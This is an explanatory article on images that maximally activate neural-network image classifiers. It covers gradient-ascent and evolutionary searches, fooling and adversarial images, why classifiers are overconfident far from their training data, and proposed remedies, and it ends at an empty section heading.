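# Images that maximally activate a classifier, and what they reveal about what it has learned

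## What a maximal-stimulus image is and how one is computed

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled photographs. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. A maximal-stimulus image is the picture that gets the highest score for a chosen label. Searching for that picture is called activation maximization, or feature visualization when the aim is to show people what some part of a network responds to.

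On an ordinary network, the search often ends at something other than an ideal example of the class, such as a perfect strawberry. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) worked with a copy of AlexNet, a widely known ImageNet network from 2012. The copy ranked the correct label first, out of 1,000, for 57.4% of held-out photographs. Their search found pictures that the network assigned to the target class with 99.99% confidence, most of which were unrecognisable to people. A picture that people cannot recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence is called a fooling image. On 50,000 real photographs, the network's median confidence in its top label was only 60.3%, and 86.7% among those it labelled correctly.

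### From pixels to scores

A network receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. The AlexNet copy takes pictures of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, describe the usual layout of such a network. Small filters slide across the picture, and each one computes a weighted sum of the patch beneath it and replaces negative results with zero. Pooling layers shrink the output by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Later filters take the output of earlier ones as input, so the early layers respond to edges and blobs of colour and the later ones to shapes and parts of objects. The last layer outputs one number per class, called the logit, which is the raw score for that label and can take any value, positive or negative.

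A further formula, the softmax, turns logits into confidences. If S_c is the logit of class c, its confidence is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Every confidence lies between zero and one, and together they add up to one.

Training sets the weights through many small corrections. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Training moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more photographs. If training goes well, the network also labels new photographs correctly, provided they come from the training distribution, the population of pictures that supplied both the training and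 test images. Accuracy figures apply only to that population. A list of 154,587 numbers can also encode television static or a repeating pattern of fox ears, and ordinary training does not correct the scores the network gives such images.

### The objective

In symbols, the maximal-stimulus image for class c is

x* = arg max over x of [ S_c(x) − R(x) ].

To compute a maximal-stimulus image, one looks for the image x that maximizes the class score minus a penalty R, called the regularizer. The regularizer might penalize extreme pixel values or large differences between neighboring pixels.

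Some limit is necessary because a logit has no upper bound. In the simplest classifier, the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, S_c(x) = w·x, so doubling every pixel value of a picture with a positive score doubles the score, and the doubling can be repeated indefinitely. Subtracting λ‖x‖², which is λ times the sum of the squared pixel values, puts the maximum at x = w/(2λ), a picture of the weights that gets fainter as λ grows. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which coined the term activation maximization, instead searched only among inputs of a fixed length, ‖x‖ = ρ. The solution for a unit in the network's first layer is again proportional to its weights, but no such formula exists for units in higher layers, so one has to search.

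### Gradient ascent

The standard search reuses the machinery of training with the roles exchanged. The weights stay frozen and the pixels move.

1. Choose a starting picture, either random pixels or the average of all the training photographs with a trace of noise.
2. Run the network on it and read off the logit of the target class.
3. Run backpropagation down to the pixels. This gives the slope of the logit for every pixel value at once.
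4. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the logit and lowers the penalty: x ← x + ε₁ ∂S_c/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x, where ε₁ and ε₂ are small step sizes.
5. Clip any value that has left the legal range of brightness.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the score reaches a chosen threshold or the steps run out.

Researchers differ on nearly every step of the procedure. Nguyen and colleagues started from the ImageNet average plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the brightness range, just enough to break the symmetry, and continued until confidence reached 99.99%. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000 steps for every image and applied the method to four more recent networks with between 4 million and 86 million weights, including a vision transformer, which doesn't use sliding filters. Clipping is also optional.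 Erhan and colleagues got worse results with it on handwritten digits, so after each step they rescaled the picture to the average length of the training examples.

The slope of the squared penalty at each pixel is proportional to the pixel's value, so every step of this loop multiplies the picture by a number slightly below one, then adds the change that raises the score. Nguyen and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 in one of their experiments. Researchers usually subtract the average training photograph from their inputs, so a value of zero stands for an average colour, and pixels fade back towards it unless raising the score keeps moving them away. This explains why such images look the way *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes them, mostly grey with a few edges and patches of colour at strategic places.

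### Logit or probability

Maximizing the confidence P_c instead of the logit S_c produces a different image. Suppose a classifier has three labels and gives an image logits of 5 for strawberry, 3 for bagel and 1 for ski mask. Softmax turns these into a confidence of 87% for strawberry. If the bagel logit falls to 0 and the ski mask logit to −2, while strawberry stays at 5, the confidence rises to 99%. The evidence for a strawberry has not changed, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With 1,000 classes and all the other logits equal, a confidence of 99.99% requires the top logit to lead by about 16, whatever its own value.

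For this reason Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the logit. They tried the probability as well and found the resulting images less distinct, which they took as confirmation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images from logits, but they point to a duller possible cause: the softmax may simply be hard to climb through. The calculus gives this some support. The slope of the probability is

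∂P_c/∂x = P_c · ( ∂S_c/∂x − Σ_j P_j ∂S_j/∂x ).

At a random starting picture, P_c may be around one in a thousand, so the factor of P_c in front of the bracket makes each step a thousand times smaller. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes that factor and leaves only the bracket. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) report that the log-probability works well in practice.

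Olah and colleagues, however, tried an equivalent reformulation and found it no better than the raw probability. The disagreement may come from a difference in set-up. The good results in the 2019 survey come from searches that a second network restricted to realistic pictures, and Olah and colleagues say that probabilities become a sound target under that kind of constraint. But if vanishing slopes were the only problem, the logarithm should have fixed it in both cases. Lowering the scores of rival classes therefore probably does matter when nothing else constrains the picture.

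Maximising the logit also has a drawback. An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, tends to raise the output for "impala" too, since the two animals look alike. According to the 2019 survey, the impala output can even end up higher, in which case the classifier does not label the image "hartebeest". A logit image thus shows what counts as evidence for a class, while a probability image shows what distinguishes the class from the other 999. Nguyen and colleagues maximised the probability when they wanted to know how certain a network could be about an unrecognisable picture.

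### Local maxima

A deep network's score is a non-convex function of the pixels, so it can have many separate peaks. Gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak, but there may be a higher one elsewhere. A maximal-stimulus image is therefore the highest-scoring image that a particular search found.

It is unclear how much the starting image matters in practice. Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting images for each unit and were surprised to get roughly the same pattern nearly every time, with nearly equal activations. But their inputs were only 28-by-28-pixel digits and 12-by-12 patches of photographs, and with 20-by-20 patches they no longer found a single optimum. On ImageNet networks, Nguyen and colleagues got a different image for the same class from each draw of the faint starting noise. The 2019 survey, however, lists the opposite problem, that different random starts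 often lead to similar images, and researchers have invented techniques to force variety. The most likely explanation is that there are very many peaks and that many of them look alike, with the same motifs in different positions.

Some of the published images may not have reached peak activation. Olah and colleagues typically ran 2,560 steps, but found that the results seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially.

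### Searching without the gradient

Backpropagation needs access to the weights. Someone who can only submit pictures and read the scores has to use trial and error. An evolutionary algorithm does this systematically by keeping a population of pictures, altering them at random, and retaining the ones that score higher.

Nguyen and colleagues used a version called MAP-Elites, which searches for pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. It keeps an archive of the best picture found so far for each class. In each round, it picks a picture from the archive at random, mutates it, and runs the result through the network. If the new picture scores higher for any class than the archived picture for that class, it replaces it. The best picture for one class can therefore descend from a picture that was first kept for another.

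The effect of a mutation depends on how the algorithm stores a picture. In the direct encoding, each pixel value is a separate gene, initially random. Each gene starts with a 10% chance of changing per generation, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations. In the indirect encoding, the genome is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One mutation can then alter the whole picture, and the network can easily produce symmetry and repetition. Searching without the gradient takes longer, because a single backward pass gives a slope for each of the 154,587 pixel values, while testing a mutation shows only whether one altered picture scored better or worse. The ImageNet runs lasted 20,000 generations with the direct encoding and 5,000 with the indirect one.

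### Where the method came from

The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1950s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. This method can only find stimuli among the images that experimenters choose to show.

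Early work on neural networks had a similar limitation, since researchers searched a dataset for the examples that activated a unit most. Erhan and colleagues objected that it was unclear how many examples to keep or how to work out what they had in common, and that perhaps only part of each example was responsible for the activation. Computing the input from scratch avoids both problems. They tried it on two kinds of three-layer network, trained without labels on either 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits or 100,000 small patches of natural photographs. The patterns for third-layer units looked like pseudo-digits in the networks trained on digits and like corners in those trained on photographs. As a check, they fed each unit's pattern to the other units in the layer, and the strong responses came mostly from the unit it was computed for. They also observed that the patterns looked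 more like pieces of images than whole examples, which is also true in much of the later work.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a full ImageNet classifier in 2013. The method is easier to use on a classifier because the class each output stands for is known in advance. Their network was trained on 1.2 million photographs and ranked the correct label among its top five for 82.3% of the validation photographs. They maximised S_c(x) − λ‖x‖², starting from a blank image, and added the average training photograph to the result. The images show recognisable parts of the target, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often repeated and seen from several angles in the same image. Simonyan and colleagues presented them as the network's notion of each class.

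They did not report the network's confidence in these images, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment, with small changes, on their AlexNet copy. With the squared penalty, confidence averaged 98.6% and parts of objects were visible. Without it, confidence rose to 99.99% and the images became mostly unrecognisable. The network was the same in both runs, so the penalty, which contains no information about foxes, helped make the fox ears visible. The ears therefore do not directly show what the network has learned.

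### Three kinds of search

Much confusion about these images comes from treating three different searches as one.

The search near a photograph looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Given a photograph x and a wrong label l, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, sought the smallest change r such that the classifier labels x + r as l and all pixel values stay in the legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label l, adjusting the weighting until the label flipped. AlexNet labelled a set of varied photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They named the results adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*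 (2026) still defines one as a natural-looking input that somebody has made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one. A school bus altered in this way still looks like a school bus because the image is practically a photograph of one, so it shows how close the label "ostrich" lies but almost nothing about what the network's ideal ostrich would be.

The free search starts from noise, or from a blank or average picture, and may change the image in any way. This is plain activation maximization, and it produces the fooling images.

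A search for natural-looking images uses an image prior, which is any constraint or model that steers the search towards pictures resembling real ones. Montavon and colleagues write the ideal version as maximising log p(c|x) + log p(x), where p(c|x) is the classifier's probability for the class and p(x) is a second model's estimate of how likely the picture x is to occur. By Bayes' rule, this sum equals log p(x|c) plus a constant, so its maximum is the most probable picture *given* the label, which is much closer to what people mean by a typical strawberry. Another way is to search over the inputs of an image-generating network, so that every candidate is an image that network can produce.

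The three differ by degree. Using no penalty is equivalent to using a p(x) that rates all pictures, including static, as equally likely. The squared penalty is equivalent to a bell curve around the average photograph, which is a very crude prior. Adding a penalty for distance from one chosen photograph turns the free search into a search near that photograph, and as the penalty grows, the result approaches the photograph itself. The same code can run both searches. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) describes a procedure that starts from either noise or a photo and can pull the picture back whenever it gets too far from the photo.

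How strong a prior to use depends on the purpose. Montavon and colleagues advise a weak prior for checking a model, perhaps no more than a preference for natural colours, because a strong one can hide the model's failures. They advise a strong prior for studying a class that the network already predicts correctly, since the search could otherwise drift to high-scoring pictures far from any real data.

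## Why an accurate classifier can be certain about a meaningless image

Even the best possible classifier can give high scores to images far from real data. This happens in a toy problem simple enough to solve by hand.

### A perfect classifier with a meaningless maximum

Suppose pictures have 10,000 pixels and come from two equally common classes, A and B. A coin toss for each pixel fixes a pattern s of plus and minus ones, which looks like static. Pixel i averages +0.05 s_i in class A and −0.05 s_i in class B. Each pixel also has its own random noise with a standard deviation of 1, twenty times the size of the signal. A single pixel is almost useless as evidence of the class, because its sign matches the pattern only 52% of the time in a class A picture.

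Bayes' rule gives the best possible classifier. Its log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable A is than B, come to

log p(A|x) − log p(B|x) = 0.1 Σ_i s_i x_i.

For a picture from class A, the average of this sum is 0.1 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 50, and the noise gives it a standard deviation of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. The classifier makes a mistake only when the sum falls below zero, five standard deviations under its average. That happens about once in 3.5 million pictures.

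If every pixel must stay between −3 and 3, a range that holds 99.7% of the values in real pictures, the picture with the highest score for A is x_i = 3s_i, the pattern at full contrast. Its log-odds are 3,000. All of its pixels match the pattern, compared with about 52% in a typical class A picture. It lies 295 units from the average of class A (2.95 per pixel, times the square root of 10,000), while typical class A pictures lie about 100 units away.

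The classifier has made no error here. Class A is about e^38,500 times less likely to produce this picture than an ordinary class A picture. But class B is e^3,000 times less likely than class A to produce it, and the log-odds compare only the two classes. The confidence p(y|x) is the probability of a label given that the picture has occurred. It doesn't measure how likely the picture was, so the image that maximizes even a perfect classifier's confidence need not resemble any member of the class.

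A classifier's accuracy alone does not determine what its highest-scoring image looks like. That image can resemble a real member of the class if the classes are different enough. In this example, the score grows without limit because both classes have the same amount of noise, which makes the log-odds a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the noise in class B had a standard deviation of 2, the score for A would peak at a faint copy of the pattern, with pixel values of about 0.08, and would fall for stronger copies.

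### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a deep network resembles a weighted sum of its pixels closely enough for the same arithmetic to work. Engineers prefer units that behave linearly because they are easier to train. If each of the n pixels in a score w·x can change by at most ε, the score rises most when every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The increase is εmn, where m is the average absolute weight, so it grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. In the toy problem m is 0.1, so moving each pixel by 0.05 against the pattern cancels all 50 points of evidence in a typical class A picture.

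For deep networks, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" replaces the linear classifier's weights with the slope of the loss at the given picture, then takes a single step that changes each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with brightness values between 0 and 1, steps of 0.25 led one network to mislabel 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A linear classifier that had an error rate of 1.6% at telling 3s from 7s got 99% of the altered digits wrong.

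The argument also covers images unrelated to any photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues used the term "rubbish class" for inputs that people would put in none of the categories, which include the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues. A linear score becomes more extreme with distance from the data, so almost any distant point should receive a confident label. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving classifiers trained on MNIST 10,000 samples of random noise and counting any confidence above 50% as an error. A deep network erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers, erred on 59.8%, so the problem does not require a deep network.

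These mistakes were concentrated in a few labels. The deep network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. Producing a fooling image for a chosen label takes slightly more work. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, taking one gradient step from random noise produced a fooling image for the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

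The noise test is weaker evidence than it appears because its inputs were not valid MNIST images. The noise had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about half of its values were negative, and MNIST pixels cannot be negative.

A radial basis function (RBF) network, a different kind of classifier, did much better on the same test, with an error rate of 0% on the noise. It scores an input by how close it is to certain stored points, so the score fades with distance. Goodfellow and colleagues did not present it as a replacement, since such networks generalise poorly and the deeper versions they tried had high error even on the training set.

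Linearity alone does not fully explain adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes two artificial classes of 100-by-100-pixel images that a linear classifier separates perfectly, and on which the usual attack produces genuine members of the other class. The same happens in the toy problem above. Subtracting 0.1 s_i from every pixel of a class A picture gives an ordinary class B picture, so the classifier's new label is correct.

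A second objection is that a network is not literally linear around a photograph. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find exactly where a network's output bends along a straight line between two inputs. Ordinary inputs and their adversarial versions lay on different linear pieces, with more bends in the adversarial directions than in random ones. These bends are less of a problem for the argument about accumulation, because a function can bend many times and still rise steeply overall.

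### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a version of the claim about distance. ReLU is a rule that replaces negative results with zero, and a ReLU network uses this rule, or a close variant, throughout. If almost any input x is multiplied by a number α, the network's confidence in some class approaches 1 as α grows. The only condition is that no two classes have identical weights in any of the regions described below, which Hein and colleagues expect of practically every trained network.

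The proof needs little more than the geometry of straight lines.

1. Each ReLU unit is either passing its input through or outputting zero. For a fixed setting of all these switches, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum plus a constant for each class. The inputs that share a setting form a region with flat sides, and there are finitely many such regions.
2. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. If one follows the line from the origin through x outwards, the line can't leave a region and come back later. Since the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually enter one and stay there.
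3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k holds the weights for the class and a_k is a constant. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of all the others by an amount that grows in proportion to α. Its confidence therefore goes to 1.

Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, cannot help because the largest logit's lead over the others still grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence inputs cannot help either.

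The theorem needs inputs of unlimited size, but the pixels of a real image have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues raise this objection themselves. To test it, they multiplied random noise images by growing factors until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixels back to the legal range. The median factor for CIFAR-10 was 8.1. The classifier still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the clipped images. At a factor of 8, clipping sets about seven-eighths of the values to full brightness, so the result is a mostly white picture with dark and coloured specks. The theorem does not cover these clipped images, but the high confidence it predicts evidently begins within the legal range.

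The theorem also does not cover smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU, which many recent networks use. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a case in which a GELU network's output diverged in both directions, although a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other.

### Remedies, from training to proof

If ordinary training never corrects a classifier's scores for meaningless images, one can add such images to the training set. In a method they called CEDA, Hein and colleagues filled half of every training batch with blurred noise and penalised the network for giving any class more probability than an even split would. A stronger version, ACET, first alters each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, then applies the penalty to the altered image. This alteration is in effect a short activation maximization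 inside every training step.

The table gives the average confidence in the top label for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. An even split between the ten classes would give each class 10%.

| Images shown to the classifier | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (other objects) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
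| Blurred noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Neither method reduced accuracy: the error rate on test photographs was 8.87% with ordinary training and with CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. The row for altered noise matters most here, because CEDA's apparent success on plain noise disappeared in a search for exceptions. ACET remained effective against a search five times as long as the one in its training, but that search had to stay within 0.3 per pixel of a noise image, a limit that a free search does not have. Neither method changed the results for photographs of unfamiliar objects.

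The theorem also still applies to networks trained with ACET. When Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling experiment, the CIFAR-10 network still reached 99.9% confidence, but the median scaling factor needed was 45.3 instead of 8.1. After clipping, the network's confidence stayed above 95% on 3.4% of the images. The result was much worse for a network trained on photographs of house numbers, whose confidence stayed above 95% on 50.2% of the images.

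To get a guarantee, one has to change the form of the classifier. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combined an ordinary network with two simple estimates of how likely a picture is, p_in for the classes of interest and p_out for pictures in general:

p(y|x) = [ q(y|x) p_in(x) + (λ/M) p_out(x) ] / [ p_in(x) + λ p_out(x) ].

Here q is the network's softmax confidence, M is the number of classes and λ is a weight, set to 1 in the paper. The formula returns q where p_in is much larger than p_out, and 1/M for every class where p_out is much larger than p_in. Each estimate is a sum of 100 bell curves, and the narrowest curve in p_out has to be wider than the widest in p_in so that p_out is always larger than p_in far from the data.

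This can work well in the toy problem if we add a background of pictures with a standard deviation of 2 per pixel. A typical class A picture fits class A better than the background by a factor of about e^3,180, so the classifier's confidence hardly changes. The full-contrast pattern fits the background better by a factor of about e^25,300, and the classifier's confidence drops from near certainty to one half.

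Meinke and Hein proved that, beyond a calculable distance, their model's confidence falls to within any chosen margin of 1/M, where M is the number of classes. They also derived an upper limit on confidence within a ball around a given input. They chose balls around random noise images in which their model's confidence could not exceed 1.1/M, or 11% for ten classes, and searched those balls for images that would fool other detection methods. Each of those methods failed on at least one dataset. The formula never changes the order of the classes, so it does not reduce accuracy.

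The guarantee is strong for images far from the training data, but *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) points out that it is not meaningful for inputs that resemble the training data. The paper offers a different method that has guarantees for unfamiliar images and loses almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes an architecture whose confidence provably falls to an even split across the classes as images move away from the training data in most directions. Confidence can stay constant in exceptional directions, but it faded along all 100 directions found by a deliberate search for bad ones.

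All these methods lower the classifier's confidence in a strange image, but they do not make the highest-scoring image look like a member of its class.

### Almost no errors, and the wrong boundary

Unlike the toy classifier, which was perfect by construction, a trained network learns only from examples, and it can reach a near-zero error rate with a boundary that is wrong in most directions. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, showed this on a problem whose correct answer is known exactly. Each input is a point described by 500 numbers, and the classifier has to tell whether it lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

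"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The network made no errors on 20 million new points, but a gradient search that stayed on the correct sphere found some. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The network also confidently placed some points on the inner sphere that were more than 2 units from the centre, well outside both spheres, and these points are the counterparts of fooling images.

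A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its units square their inputs, and its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, Σ α_i z_i² = 1, where the z_i are the input's coordinates along the ellipsoid's axes. The classifier is perfect if and only if all 500 coefficients α_i lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, yet well over half of its coefficients were outside that range (the paper gives 325 in one place and 394 in another).

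A random point on a sphere in 500 dimensions spreads its length over all the axes, so the sum depends almost entirely on the average of the coefficients, and coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. The classifier makes a mistake only on points that lie mostly along a few axes with wrong coefficients. Random sampling almost never produces such a point, but a gradient search moves directly toward one.

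More training doesn't necessarily help. Gilmer and colleagues also trained this network further from a perfect solution, with every coefficient in range. The average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Training minimises the average loss over the training distribution, and inputs that almost never occur have almost no weight in that average. The failure is not inevitable, because the squaring network did reach a perfect solution when trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples.

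"Adversarial Spheres" proves a theorem that applies to every classifier that tries to tell two concentric spheres apart. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest misclassified point is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% means the average distance is at most about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles that limit, to about 0.21. The distances measured in trained networks were close to the limit.

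It is doubtful how much of this applies to photographs, because the theorem relies on data spread evenly over a sphere and real images are far more structured. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry alone did not force them to be so close. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that even on the spheres, a method based on distances between data points gives a nearly perfect classifier that withstands attack. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The observation about averages does seem likely to apply to photographs, because photo classifiers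 also learn by minimising an average loss.

### Adding a model of which pictures are likely

If the problem is that p(y|x) leaves out how likely the image is, one could estimate p(x) separately and refuse to label improbable images. A generative model is a network trained to capture the distribution of its training images. It can produce new images and, in many designs, estimate p(x) by assigning a probability density to any given image.

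*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) tested the idea with Glow, a generative model that computes this density exactly. After training on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, Glow gave the CIFAR-10 test photographs an average of 3.46 bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. Photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data, averaged 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in each image, that gap makes the density of a typical house-number photograph about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

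Two other types of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five copies of Glow did not remove it. The effect does not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihoods to images of animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explained why a restricted version of Glow assigns higher density to house numbers than to photographs. The two datasets have roughly the same average image, but house numbers vary less around it. The model's log-density curves downwards away from that average, so images closer to it score higher, whatever they show. To check this, they reduced the contrast of the photographs, which pulled all the pixels towards grey, and the density rose. A search that maximised such a density would move towards blank images rather than realistic ones.

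### The most likely picture and a typical one

The preference for flat images is less of a defect than it seems, because in high dimensions the most likely point is usually nothing like a typical sample. In the toy problem, the density of class A is highest at the class average, a faint copy of the pattern with no noise. Each pixel is individually most likely to be near its average, but a real picture has 10,000 pixels that vary independently, and their deviations almost always add up to a distance of about 100 from the class average. The density at the average is about e^5,000 times higher than at a typical picture, yet class A never produces anything like the average, because the region around it has so little volume compared with the shell at distance 100.

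Statisticians call that shell the typical set, meaning the samples whose log-density is close to the distribution's average log-density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that this is why generative models assign high density to flat images. One of their examples, a model trained on pictures of clothing, gives its highest density to an all-black image but has never been observed to generate one. The sum log p(c|x) + log p(x), which the previous section gave as the ideal objective for finding natural-looking images, has the same weakness. Maximising it for class A gives the noiseless average, which is more informative than the full-contrast pattern but still unlike any real member of the class.

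They proposed rejecting images whose density is unusually high or unusually low. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It failed completely in other cases, such as when a different generative model, trained on clothing, gave pictures of letters almost the same range of densities as clothing. The test then flagged only 1% of the letter batches, even with 25 images in each. Choi and colleagues had earlier considered typicality as an explanation, but did not think it was a crucial factor.

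Another problem is that the test checks only the density, so a deliberate search could presumably pass it by holding the density at its typical value while raising the class score. The toy problem allows this, because some pictures at a distance of 100 from the class average match the pattern at nearly every pixel and have log-odds above 1,000.

### Generative classifiers

One can also build a classifier from generative models that estimate p(x|y) for each class, and label a picture with the class that makes it most likely. That does not automatically remove the extreme scores. In the toy problem, applying Bayes' rule to exact models of the two classes gives the same log-odds as before, with the same maximum of 3,000. The advantage is that the separate densities are still available, and both are tiny for the full-contrast pattern.

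In an early test, Goodfellow and colleagues found that small adversarial changes raised a generative model's error rate on MNIST digits from 0.88% to 97.5%. They concluded that being generative was not enough to protect a model from such changes, though some other form of generative training might still work.

Researchers have since had better results with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. To classify an image, they compare how well the model accounts for it under each label. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) summarises findings that these classifiers make errors similar to human ones, are less affected by misleading correlations in the training data, and have some resistance to adversarial examples. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that they are more accurate than ordinary classifiers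 on both familiar data and realistically altered data, but describes the computation needed to run them as "impractically high".

An option that takes less compute is to train a small classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model. According to *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), the resulting classifier meaningfully resists adversarial changes on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It is still less robust than the best networks trained directly against such changes, and less accurate on ordinary images. The most robust classifiers on the standard ranking still depended on that direct training in early 2026. Nearly all of this evidence concerns slightly altered photographs or natural changes in the data, so it is only indirect evidence about what a free search from noise would find in a generative classifier.

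## Searching with no requirement that the image look natural

Nguyen and colleagues hoped their search would produce recognisable images rather than fooling ones. They had some reason to expect this, because visitors to Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by picking the ones they like, had already evolved recognisable objects with the same kind of picture-generating code. AlexNet's top label for these pictures was often related to the name the visitor had chosen. The search could therefore reach pictures that both people and the network recognise, but when the network's confidence was the only criterion, it mostly found images that people could not recognise.

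### Digits, then photographs

The experiment used the AlexNet copy and LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits with a 0.94% error rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran the evolutionary search MAP-Elites on each network, once with the direct encoding and once with the indirect one.

The direct encoding stores every pixel separately, so a digit image takes 784 grey values and a 256-by-256 colour picture takes 196,608 numbers for hue, saturation and brightness. The indirect encoding draws the picture with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), whose units apply simple functions to each pixel's coordinates. A bell curve applied to the horizontal coordinate makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and a sine wave applied to the vertical coordinate makes a pattern repeat from top to bottom. Each CPPN starts with no units between input and output and gains them by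 mutation, so the first pictures are simple.

Both encodings succeeded quickly on digits. With the direct encoding, every run found images for all ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. By generation 200, median confidence was 99.99% for both encodings. The direct images look like static. The CPPN images contain more strokes. They don't look like digits either, but the strokes are not arbitrary. Images for 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

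Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because it had learned from only 60,000 images, and that a network trained on 1.3 million photographs might be harder to fool. The results with the direct encoding partly supported this. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 21.59%, although the search found static-like images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. With CPPNs, the median reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations, about the same as the network's median confidence in photographs it labels correctly (86.7%).

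### Stitching without a baseball

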